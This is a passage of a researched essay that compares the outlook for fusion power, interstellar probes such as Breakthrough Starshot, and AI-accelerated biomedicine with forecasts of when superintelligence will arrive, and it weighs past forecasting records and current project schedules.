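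Another difficulty is the supply of tritium, which fusion plants would burn with deuterium. Deuterium comes from seawater, but tritium hardly exists in nature and decays with a half-life of about twelve years. Evans, in *The fusion industry must rise to its tritium challenge*, estimates the available stock at 20 to 30 kilograms, produced by heavy-water fission reactors such as Canada's. A plant continuously producing one gigawatt of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms a year, so the entire stock would last it four to six months.

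A plant therefore has to make its own tritium. Engineers want to surround the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium atom and releases one neutron, so the blanket has to produce at least one tritium atom per neutron. Some neutrons will escape or hit something else, and to make up for them designers add materials such as beryllium or lead that multiply neutrons. The lithium may also need to be enriched, raising the share of the useful isotope, lithium-6, from 7.6% to around 40%. The existing enrichment process uses large quantities of mercury, and the United States banned it in 1963.

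According to MIT PSFC's *First steps towards measuring fusion fuel self-sufficiency*, a team at MIT's fusion centre was the first to measure the full breeding ratio of an experiment, meaning the number of tritium atoms made per tritium atom burned. The ratio was 0.000357, and a plant needs more than 1. It was this low because the team used only 100 millilitres of lithium salt and most of the neutrons missed it. The experiment was mainly a check on computer models, which it helped to confirm, but the evidence that a full-size lithium blanket would breed enough tritium still comes from those models. Jassby (2024) thinks self-sufficiency may be unattainable (*The fuel supply quandary of fusion power reactors*).

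For fusion power to expand, plants must breed more tritium than they burn, because each new plant needs a starting stock. A plant that makes one gigawatt of electricity would burn about 140 kilograms a year. At a breeding ratio of 1.05, it would have 7 kilograms a year to spare, before decay, and at 1.01 only 1.4 kilograms. A difference of a few hundredths in the ratio could therefore determine whether going from a handful of plants to thousands takes years or decades.

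The neutrons, which carry four-fifths of the reaction's energy, also damage the machine by knocking atoms in its steel out of place and making the steel radioactive. Nobody can test materials under realistic conditions yet, because no existing source produces enough neutrons of the right energy. Spain is building such a source, but it won't start up until the 2030s.

Damage would also raise the price of fusion electricity. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, has warned that a failure in the plasma chamber could shut a plant down for months of repairs. Nearly all of a fusion plant's cost is construction, so if the plant runs only half the time, its electricity has to be priced about twice as high. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, told the Financial Times that he expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but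 in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most.

### The schedules in late 2026

| Project | Milestone | Date | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, United States | Starts operating, then Q above 1 | "In coming months", as of August 2026 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company raising money |
| Orion, United States | On the grid and operating | End of 2028 | Helion, a company raising money |
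| BEST, China | Generates some electricity | About 2030 | State-backed programme |
| ARC, United States | 400 megawatts to the grid | Early 2030s | Commonwealth Fusion Systems |
| ITER, France | Research starts; burns deuterium and tritium | 2034; 2039 | Intergovernmental project |
| STEP, Britain | Prototype power plant | About 2040 | Government programme |

Commonwealth has the strongest case of the private companies. SPARC is a tokamak whose unusually powerful magnets let it be much smaller than ITER. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, as saying that the machine was "about 80% complete" in August. The company had originally planned to switch it on in 2025. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) gives the company's argument that SPARC uses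 the same physics as older tokamaks, that reviewers worried mainly about whether anyone could make the magnets, and that staff have now tested 13 of the main ones. The design also aims for a Q above 10, so the machine could fall well short of its target and still pass 1.

Shankland works for Commonwealth, but this part of the argument is persuasive, and SPARC could plausibly reach scientific breakeven in the next few years. That would not address most of the list above, because SPARC has no turbines or breeding blanket and runs in short pulses. Its successor, ARC, has to do nearly everything else for the first time, and it is scheduled to be on the grid in Virginia in the early 2030s. Proctor (2026), in *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*, reports that the company has published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics. Those papers help with the plasma, which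 was already the best-understood part. Commonwealth has raised $4 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

Helion is the doubtful exception. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from a 50-megawatt plant called Orion, starting in 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had since removed from its website the prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. Its public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, said this summer that the plant would certainly not reach full power in 2028. She said the contract requires Orion to "be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028". A plant can be connected to the grid and operating while it takes in more electricity than it sends out, so Helion may meet that condition without reaching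 engineering breakeven.

Helion has also lowered the target for its prototype, Polaris. It once said that Polaris would make net electricity as soon as 2024, but it now promises only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which any amount would satisfy. In papers published this year, the physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses, and another physicist, Karl Lackner, doubted that the fuel's ions could stay much hotter than its electrons, which Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it recovers electrical energy far more efficiently than older machines did, and that it can finish each pulse before the ions cool. Outsiders can't easily judge these claims, because the company publishes much less than its competitors. Investors seem untroubled, as Helion's latest funding round grew to $500 million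 a week after Neuhauser's article (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that ITER's assembly is about six months ahead of the 2024 plan. A crew lowered the seventh of the tokamak's nine sections into place in late November. France wants the technologies needed to build a European pilot plant to be ready by 2035. Britain's STEP has a target date of 2040, though Evans writes only of "the 2040s".

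### What companies and independent experts expect

In the Fusion Industry Association's 2026 survey of 56 companies, 71% expected a fusion plant to deliver power to the grid "by the 2030s", according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) noted in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* that the share was about three in four in 2022. The steady share is mildly encouraging, but the 2030s span ten years, so a company's expected date can slip by several years without changing its answer.

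These companies also have a strong reason to name an early date. They told the association that funding was their main short-term challenge, and investors are unlikely to wait until 2050. A company that expected to need that long would struggle to raise money and might not exist to be surveyed, so the results would lean towards early dates even if every company answered honestly.

Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, has no investors to persuade, although his laboratory depends on public money for fusion. He is confident that a pilot plant could make more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. He expects about ten years of testing after that, and a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. Jassby, who used to work at the same laboratory, thinks that even the pilot plants can't realistically be built for "a great many decades".

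Cowley's dates are a reasonable central estimate. They put engineering breakeven about ten years after 2030, Metaculus's median for general AI. The order is less clear with later AI forecasts. The AI researchers' median for high-level machine intelligence is 2047, which on Cowley's schedule is after a working pilot plant and close to the first commercial reactor.

Metaculus's 20% chance that fusion will supply over a tenth of the world's energy within five years of AGI looks high next to Cowley's dates. If AGI came in 2030, the five years would end before Cowley expects even one pilot plant, so the forecast makes sense only if AI greatly speeds up fusion or AGI arrives much later.

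### How earlier fusion forecasts fared

For about seventy years, people have predicted that fusion power would arrive sooner than it has. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that a way to control the release of fusion energy would be found within two decades. A panel at RAND in 1964 expected controlled fusion power in the mid-1980s. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency drew up a plan whose fastest version had a demonstration plant running in 1990, and in 1980 Congress passed a law that set the turn of the century as the goal.

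Sometimes forecasters got the physics wrong as well as the date. About sixty years ago John Nuckolls, a researcher at Livermore, predicted that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would ignite fusion fuel. When NIF achieved ignition, its lasers delivered two million joules. Kim Budil, the laboratory's current director, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that Nuckolls had worked with a pencil and a one-dimensional model. The real capsule was much harder to compress than the model implied.

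Between 2011 and 2024, ITER's planned start date slipped by 18 years. In 2011 its managers delayed the first plasma from 2016 to 2019. A year later they moved it to 2020, and in 2016 they moved it to 2025. Under the 2024 plan, operation starts in 2034, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The 18-year figure slightly exaggerates the delay, because the 2025 plasma would have been a brief test with much of the machine missing, while the 2034 plasma will begin two years of research. The date for burning deuterium and tritium, which matters more, moved from 2035 in the 2016 plan to 2039 in the 2024 plan.

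Takeda and colleagues tried to measure the trend across the whole field. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar for texts that said how far off fusion was, and found 45 from 1986 to 2022. They took the estimate from each text, using the midpoint of any range, and fitted separate curves to the estimates for a first plant on the grid and for a commercial plant. On the curve for the first plant, fusion was 19.3 years away in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. They conclude that the joke about fusion always being thirty years away is wrong and that progress is accelerating.

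In calendar years, the expected date was 2012 for someone writing in 1993, 2031 in 2003, 2041 in 2013 and still 2041 in 2023. It moved back 29 years between 1993 and 2013, then didn't change over the next decade. That stability is new for fusion, and it is better news than the long history of delays would suggest.

The data are weak, though. In straight-line fits to the same numbers, the expected wait shortens by 2.5 years per decade for a first demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one (one sentence of the paper swaps the two slopes), but neither trend is statistically significant. If the lines continued, the wait would reach zero around 2105 for the demonstration plant and 2100 for the commercial one, which puts them in the wrong order. The curves fit better, but they can bend freely, and their recent downturn depends on a few texts. Some of those texts repeat fusion companies' hopes.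 For example, Takeda and colleagues count a 2022 article as "8 years" because most companies expected no fusion power on the grid before the 2030s.

About a dozen of the 45 entries just repeat the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. Takeda and colleagues counted them as forecasts, reasoning that a writer who repeats a number probably agrees with it. They even counted a book written "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away" as a forecast of fifty years. Including the joke also hides any real change in opinion, because its number stays the same whatever happens in the laboratories.

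Some forecasts in their table have held up. In 1989 a committee under John Holdren expected large-scale commercial fusion in 2015 at the earliest, and probably in 2030 or later. By contrast, a 2005 text gives 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, and a 2016 text says that commercial fusion electricity was "probably still 10 years away".

### Did the money never come?

Many fusion researchers reply that the early forecasts were conditional on budgets that governments never provided. The 1976 plan supports them. It set out five levels of spending, with a demonstration plant in 1990 at the highest and in 2005 at the second lowest. The plan predicted that fusion would never arrive at the lowest level, which kept the budget roughly flat. Congress didn't fund any of the faster versions, and later budgets fell below even the flat one, so the lack of a demonstration plant is consistent with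 the plan's forecast.

But dates have also slipped for projects that did get money. Congress funded NIF, whose scientists aimed to ignite fuel by 2012 and succeeded ten years later. When Helion announced that it had raised $500 million, it also set 2024 as the date for Polaris to produce net electricity. And when Bécoulet listed the causes of ITER's latest delay in a presentation, he included late deliveries, quality problems, trouble with the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans", but not a lack of money.

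With more money in the 1960s, Livermore could have built a 1,000-joule laser sooner and learned sooner that it was two thousand times too weak. Fusion would probably be further along today, but the original forecast would still have been wrong. Funding better explains ITER's early delays. The United States left in 1998 over the €10 billion price, and the remaining partners redesigned the machine at half the cost. A dispute over the site took another year and a half. I think money explains a good deal of the delay in the twenty years before 2010, but not the slips since then.

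Even if a lack of money explains fusion's past delays, a forecast of when it will arrive should include the chance that nobody pays for it. Investors are now providing the kind of funding that researchers asked for. Companies in the association's survey raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, out of $14.24 billion over six years. If SPARC and its rivals are still years behind schedule in the mid-2030s, it will be much harder to blame fusion's delays on underfunding.

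### Would anyone still want it?

Fusion could also work technically but fail commercially. Solar panels cost $6 per watt in 2000 and cost about 12 cents today, according to TechSpot. A fusion plant will have to compete with solar power and batteries at whatever they cost when it opens.

If a fusion plant has to compete with electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, runs 80% of the time, and must earn its owners 8% of the construction cost each year, they can spend at most about $3,500 per kilowatt on building it, even if fuel, staff and repairs are free. For a plant of ARC's size, that is $1.4 billion. The most recent large fission reactors in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost roughly four times as much per kilowatt, and a fusion plant needs the same turbines and cooling plus a more complicated source of heat. Costs may fall as companies build more plants, but builders of large reactors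 wait years to apply what they learned from the last one, while solar factories make panels by the hundred million and can improve them every few months.

Solar power has limits that the price of a panel doesn't reflect. Batteries can store electricity from noon until midnight, but storing it from July until January is too expensive at present prices, and some countries have little sun or little land. Some buyers will also pay extra for steady power. Microsoft has a contract with Helion, Google has one with Commonwealth, and three more fusion companies have similar agreements. This demand could support a sizeable industry of perhaps a few hundred plants, which would still supply far less than a tenth of the world's energy.

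Nuclear fission has never supplied a tenth of the world's energy, although the first fission plant to feed a grid opened in 1954 and fission produced more than a sixth of the world's electricity in the 1990s. If fusion followed the same path from a first commercial plant in 2050, it would not supply a tenth of the world's energy this century either. Superintelligence could then arrive as late as 2100 and still come before mature fusion power.

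## How far away is interstellar travel?

Breakthrough Starshot, the best-known plan to reach another star within a human lifetime, has no building site or target date, unlike fusion projects, and its managers put it on hold in 2024. The main obstacle is distance. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.24 light years (40 trillion kilometres) away. At Voyager 1's speed of 17 kilometres a second, the trip would take about 75,000 years. A craft travelling at a tenth of light speed would be about 1,800 times as fast as Voyager 1.

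### Why chemical rockets can't do it

A rocket moves by throwing propellant backwards. How fast it ends up going depends on the speed of the exhaust and on how much of the rocket is propellant:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the rocket's total change in speed, vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass with full tanks and m₁ is the mass with empty tanks. Because of the logarithm, each increase in target speed equal to the exhaust speed multiplies the required starting mass by 2.7.

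The best chemical engines have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second. To reach a tenth of light speed, which is 6,700 times faster, a rocket would need a starting mass about 10^2,900 times its final mass. The observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter. Even a thousand-year flight would need over 10^122 kilograms of propellant for each kilogram that arrived. According to the National Space Society, the rocket engineer Krafft Ehricke tried in 1971 to predict the most advanced mission possible with known technology. He chose a nuclear rocket with a core of uranium plasma and an exhaust speed of up to 61 kilometres a second. Nobody has built one, and to reach a tenth of light speed it would still need a starting mass more than 10^213 times its final mass.

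The second limit is energy, and it applies to any engine. One kilogram moving at a tenth of light speed has about 4.5 × 10^14 joules of kinetic energy. A 1,000-tonne ship, a little over twice the mass of the International Space Station, would have about 4.5 × 10^20 joules at that speed, roughly three quarters of the energy the world now uses in a year.

That figure assumes a perfect engine and a ship that doesn't stop. Millis (2011), in *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions*, gives the rocket equation in terms of energy and takes an exhaust speed of 3% of light speed as typical of nuclear designs. With that engine, the 1,000-tonne ship would need nearly two years of world energy use to reach a tenth of light speed, and more than fifty years' worth if it also had to stop. Stopping takes so much more energy because the ship has to accelerate all of its braking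 fuel first. A nuclear ship would carry this energy in its fuel rather than draw it from the grid, but somebody would still have to produce the fuel.

### Bombs and fusion engines

Physicists have designed several craft that could, on paper, reach a few per cent of light speed or more:

| Design | Mass at launch | Energy source | Top speed, share of light speed | Time to Proxima Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
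| Nuclear pulse ship, 1968 | 400,000 tonnes | Nuclear bombs | 3% | About 130 years |
| Daedalus, 1978 | 54,000 tonnes | Fusion pellets | 12% | Under 40 years |
| Metal laser sail, 1984 | 1 tonne | 65-gigawatt laser | 11% | About 40 years |
| Breakthrough Starshot, 2018 model | 3.6 grams | Laser array of up to 200 gigawatts | 20% | 21 years |

The nuclear pulse ship came out of Project Orion, which ran in the United States in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The ship would drop bombs behind itself, and each explosion would push against a heavy plate mounted on shock absorbers. Small models flew successfully on TNT charges, according to *Xenology*. In *Interstellar transport*, Dyson (1968) scaled the idea up to a starship, with bombs making up about three quarters of its mass.

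Orion is the only one of the four designs whose energy source already exists in a usable form. A 1963 treaty made it illegal by banning nuclear explosions in space, and its backers shelved the work soon after. Freeman Dyson himself turned against it. When friends asked whether he would revive Orion if the money appeared, he answered with an "emphatic no", because the ship "leaves its radioactive mess behind it wherever it goes" (Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight Goes Mainstream* (2012) reprints the passage).

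In the Daedalus study, members of the British Interplanetary Society designed a probe that would fire beams of electrons at small pellets of deuterium and helium-3 and use a magnetic field to direct the resulting plasma out of the back. It would burn about 50,000 tonnes of fuel in just under four years, then coast past Barnard's Star, six light years away. Helium-3 is so scarce on Earth that the designers proposed collecting it from Jupiter's atmosphere.

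A ship like this needs much more advanced fusion technology than a power station does. Daedalus would ignite 250 pellets a second, about 25 times the rate of a laser fusion power plant, and about 30 billion in all. The engine would not need turbines or a tritium-breeding blanket, but nobody could repair it on the way. If interstellar travel requires fusion engines, it will almost certainly come after fusion power.

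### Laser sails and Breakthrough Starshot

A laser sail avoids the rocket equation because the craft needs no propellant. Light carries momentum, so a laser on or near Earth can push the craft by its reflective sail. The laser could run on any source of electricity, so this route doesn't depend on fusion.

The push is very weak, though. A gigawatt of light bouncing off a perfect mirror exerts less than 7 newtons, about the weight of a large can of beans. In 1984 the physicist Robert Forward proposed accelerating a metal sail 3.6 kilometres across for three years, using a beam from an optic 1,000 kilometres wide. A stronger beam would have overheated the sail, because metal absorbs some of the light. Two years later he proposed sails of transparent materials such as diamond, which absorb over 100,000 times less. A small sail of this kind could take a very intense beam and finish accelerating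 in minutes, while it was still close enough for a much smaller optic to keep the beam on it.

Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced with Stephen Hawking in 2016, builds on that idea. In *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model*, Parkin (2018) looked for the cheapest design that would reach 20% of light speed. His design has a sail 4.1 metres wide, a one-gram payload and a laser array 2.7 kilometres across. The sail initially accelerates at 14,900 times Earth's gravity and reaches full speed in nine minutes. By then, light takes more than two minutes to travel to the sail and back, so the laser can't follow the sail's movements and the sail has to keep itself centred in the beam.

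Each shot would use 63 gigawatt-hours, 2.9% of which would become the craft's kinetic energy. The electricity would cost about $6 million, compared with $8 billion for the array. The $8 billion figure assumes that lasers cost one cent per watt, a ten-thousandth of the price in 2018. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* gives a current price of $100 per watt. At that price, 200 gigawatts of lasers would cost $20 trillion. A design with fewer lasers and a longer pulse would cost less, but still far more than anyone has spent on a spacecraft.

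Starshot also needs to combine about 100 million lasers into one beam, and researchers have combined only tens in a laboratory. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, puts the laser array about five orders of magnitude beyond present technology in size and power. The sail would be as close to the target star as Earth is to the Sun, or closer, for only about 80 minutes, and would then have to send its findings home with a transmitter that weighs almost nothing. The aim is to return 100 kilobytes, roughly one small photograph, possibly over decades, although Milner had wanted video. The sail couldn't serve for the self-replicating probes that Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have studied, because those have to stop at their target and the sail has no way to brake.

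People who worked on Starshot disagree about its present state. Milner pledged $100 million, but the physicist Philip Lubin, whose work inspired the project, told Scientific American that it spent about $4.5 million. *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (Benford, 2026) estimates $25 million. Benford, who led the sail team, argues that the first phase was only meant to look for fatal flaws and found none, and he says the project is paused, not cancelled. By his own account, however, the solutions are at level 2 of NASA's nine-level readiness scale, meaning that engineers have formulated a concept but not yet proved it by experiment. Lubin thinks a launch will take "30 to 50 years of very hard work", which nobody is currently funding.

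Some research continues elsewhere. *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* (Williams, 2026) reports that engineering students at Cornell have released small free-flying sails in orbit. *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a new ultrathin sail material. The headline's 20 years is close to Starshot's original figure, but at the speed the article gives, 15% of light speed, the trip would take 28 years. A better sail would help, but the lasers are further from ready than the sail.

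### The wait calculation

If engines keep improving, a later, faster craft could overtake a probe that leaves early, and the money spent on the first probe would have achieved very little. In 2006 Andrew Kennedy described what he called the wait calculation, which finds the launch date that minimizes the total of the years before launch and the years of travel.

*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) gives a rule for when to launch instead of waiting for faster spacecraft. If top speed grows by 4.72% a year, doubling every 15 years, waiting one more year shortens the trip by about 4.5%. For a trip longer than about 22 years, that saves more than a year, so the later craft arrives first. For a trip that would take a century with today's craft, the best plan is to wait 33 years and then fly for 22, arriving after 55 years instead of 100. For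 Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, waiting no longer brings an earlier arrival once a craft can reach 19.6% of light speed, almost exactly Starshot's target.

The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. Kennedy assumed 1.4% a year and found that the earliest possible arrival at Barnard's Star was 712 years away. René Heller got his higher rate by drawing a line from the speed of a steam locomotive in 1804 to that of Voyager 1 in 2015, and he doesn't claim that the trend will continue. It may already have stopped, since Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 and is still the fastest craft leaving the solar system. If speeds had doubled every 15 years since its launch, the record would now be nearly ten times higher.

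Expecting superintelligence soon is a much stronger reason to delay a launch than either growth rate. If AI has a fair chance of designing far better engines in the 2030s, launching a slow probe in 2029 makes little sense as a way to reach another star first.

Fermi Explorer, a nonprofit near Seattle, wants to launch a small craft towards Alpha Centauri before the end of 2029 for less than $15 million. Solar-powered ion engines would push the craft through a series of ever closer passes by the Sun, where a given amount of thrust adds the most energy. The trip would take about 80,000 years. That is longer than Voyager 1's 75,000 years, even though the new craft would be faster, because Alpha Centauri is moving and will be about six light years away by then.

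Gibson (2026), in *Mankind's first journey to another star set for 2029 launch*, notes that missions that leave later will probably arrive first. This is almost certain if anyone builds something like Starshot, since a sail launched in 2075 would arrive before 2100. But the wait calculation matters only to someone who wants to arrive first, and Fermi Explorer's founders want to be the first to set out. They hope others will follow with something faster.

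### Earlier forecasts of interstellar flight

Dyson predicted in 1968 that voyages in ships like his could begin in about 200 years if economic growth continued at the same rate. In 1982 Brice Cassenti extrapolated the speeds of vehicles and also got about two centuries. Marc Millis based his 2011 estimate on energy and put the first mission roughly two centuries away. Over those four decades the expected date moved from about 2170 to about 2200 or later, so the predicted wait shrank little or not at all.

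None of these forecasts has failed yet, because their dates are still far off, but Dyson's condition of 4% annual growth has not been met. At that rate, roughly the American growth rate of the 1960s, an economy becomes about 2,500 times larger in 200 years. American growth has since averaged about 2.8%, and at that rate the same expansion takes around 285 years.

Millis's result is less certain than its agreement with the others suggests. He assumed that humanity would devote the same share of its energy to an interstellar mission as the United States devoted to Space Shuttle launches in the year that share was highest, about 1.3 millionths. On that assumption, sending a ten-tonne probe to stop at Alpha Centauri, with results back on Earth within 75 years of launch, would not be possible until about 2460. The date would be 2247 if energy use grew one standard deviation faster than its average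 rate, and 7343 if it grew one standard deviation slower.

The date also depends on the size of the probe. Millis's projections start in 2007, when 1.3 millionths of the world's energy, the share used in his test, was about 6.5 × 10^14 joules. One Starshot launch would take 2.3 × 10^14 joules. By that test, humanity already had enough energy to send a few grams to another star, but it did not have the necessary laser.

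Shorter forecasts have done worse. Orion's engineers planned to send ships to Mars and Venus, but none flew. In 2017, Heller gave Starshot's nominal launch date as about 2040. Lubin's estimate of 30 to 50 years, published in 2025, puts the launch between 2055 and 2075, at least 15 years later. In the 2010s, NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, founded a programme to work out how to send people to another star within a century. According to Scientific American, it has achieved little.

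### Arrival or launch?

Even if Starshot's lasers were ready today, a probe would not reach Proxima Centauri until 2048, and its first signal would not reach Earth until 2052. On Lubin's dates, a probe would arrive between about 2076 and 2096. The AI researchers' median forecast for high-level machine intelligence is 2047, earlier than any of these arrival dates. People who disagree by decades about when superintelligence will come can therefore agree that it will probably come before any craft reaches another star. Even someone who expects it as late as 2070 could be fairly confident of this.

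"Superintelligence before the first purpose-built launch" is a much stronger claim because it excludes the travel time. If Fermi Explorer keeps to its schedule, it will leave before April 2030, the Metaculus median for a general AI system, which need not be superintelligent. The project may well be late. Boyle (2026) reports in *Fermi Explorer team plans to launch a probe* that its fundraising campaign began only in September, and a week later it was still looking for bids and payloads (张 (2026), in *小型探测器拟二○二九年底前飞往半人马座α星，全程耗时约八万年*). But the technology exists. In *NASA has launched five interstellar missions*, Plait sees little point in the mission because five NASA probes are already leaving the solar system, yet he considers it feasible and "not even improbable". None of those five is aimed at a particular star, so Fermi Explorer would be the first purpose-built interstellar launch.

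Even if superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, one $15 million project could launch an interstellar craft first. The prediction that superintelligence will come before interstellar travel is much safer if the craft must also arrive within a century, because nobody is now funding such a launch and Lubin's earliest date for one is 2055.

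## Which biotechnology milestones might superintelligence precede?

A superintelligence that arrived in the next few years would almost certainly precede all the usual biotechnology milestones: a large extension of healthy life, cures for most major diseases, and whole brain emulation. Even after chemists have made a new drug, doctors have to give it to patients and wait for the results, which can take four months for a skin disease and decades for ageing. This delay, like a starship's travel time, also limits how soon a superintelligence could achieve these milestones.

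### Longer healthy lives

The futurist Ray Kurzweil offers the earliest dates for longevity escape velocity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter sceptical of him, he said in 2024 that by 2029 a diligent person would "get back a full year" for every year that passed. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) gives 2030 as the date in his 2024 book. Kurzweil, now 78, expects it around 2032, according to Ynetnews. The predicted wait was about six years in 2024 and is still about six years two years later. He also claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, which did not happen.

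The Metaculus forecast of 2054 is about the life expectancy of a whole country, while Kurzweil's is about a person who gets the best available treatment. His version is easier to achieve but much harder to check, because nobody can measure how many years a treatment has added to one living person's life.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggests that AI could help to double the human lifespan to 150. Curing diseases one at a time would not achieve this. From about the age of 30, a person's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, so halving the risk at every age adds only about eight years of life. To get from 75 to 150 this way, medicine would have to halve the risk more than nine times, to less than 1/600 of its current level. Slowing ageing itself would achieve much more. If the risk doubled every sixteen years instead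 of every eight, life expectancy would be about 120.

Amodei notes that some drugs already increase rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50%, but nobody has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in people. He also calls the doubling "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, that rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. Rich countries have few of those deaths left to prevent.

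### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei claims more broadly that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Those 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would do the work of a whole research staff, including choosing experiments and directing robots or people to carry them out.

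Amodei starts from the idea that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial system CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, AIs could pursue many at once. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often.

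He names five things that would still limit it: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He is therefore very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, although he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

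The history of CRISPR supports only part of this. Cleverer biologists might have saved most of those 25 years. But after scientists turned CRISPR into an editing tool in 2012, regulators didn't approve the first treatment based on it until late 2023, and much of that time was spent on testing.

Amodei's list of results is a reasonable definition of "cures for most major diseases". It includes reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections, cures for most genetic diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a fall of at least 95% in both cancer cases and deaths. In 2024, he thought all this could happen within 7 to 12 years on an aggressive AI timeline, or between 2031 and 2036.

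His figures don't support the cancer target, however. He says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. To meet the target, AI would have to do more than compress 50 to 100 years of the current trend into a shorter period.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, also predicts a century of technological progress in a decade, but it expects drug development to speed up less, because human trials are hard to accelerate. On this view, the century of progress could happen without any advances in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation moved fast enough.

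### AI-discovered drugs in late 2026

Companies have used AI to find drugs for years, but the US drug regulator, the FDA, has not yet fully approved one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November. A drug has to pass three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in up to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with an alternative in up to 3,000. These candidates have reached phase 3 or gone beyond it:

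| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Stage | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to assess over 13,000 compounds, alongside physics simulation | FDA review | Decision in March 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Optimised an antibody | Phase 3 since January 2026 | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Found both the protein to attack and the molecule | Phase 3 since September 2026 | Results in October 2029 |

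Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has the best results. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. It also beat Sotyktu, an approved pill that blocks the same protein, completely clearing the skin of 35% of patients compared with Sotyktu's 14%, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first AI drug, though the research president of Nimbus, which discovered it, says that is "not the term I would use".

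Rentosertib is a better test of what AI can discover, but the evidence for the drug is still limited. In its 12-week phase 2a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the top dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026), which develops rentosertib, calls the drug's new trial the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. GB-0895 entered phase 3 eight months earlier, so the claim is true only if GB-0895 doesn't count as such a drug.

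AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but Bilodeau (2026) points out in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that this advantage may not last in later trials. That would make sense, because a well-designed molecule can be safe and still not help the patient if the theory of the disease is wrong. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got past an early trial.

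Nothing here looks like a tenfold acceleration. But Nimbus identified its compound in 2020, when AI was far weaker than it is now, so these drugs are poor evidence of what today's models could discover, though better evidence of how long the rest of drug development takes.

### A drug programme with instant discovery

A drug programme might take five years for discovery and animal tests, one for phase 1, two for phase 2, three for phase 3 and one for regulatory review. That total of twelve years is fairly typical (Bilodeau gives a figure of up to 15). If a superintelligence did the first five years' work in an afternoon, the programme would still take seven years, making it only 1.7 times as fast. If the superintelligence started on 1 January 2028, patients could buy the drug in 2035.

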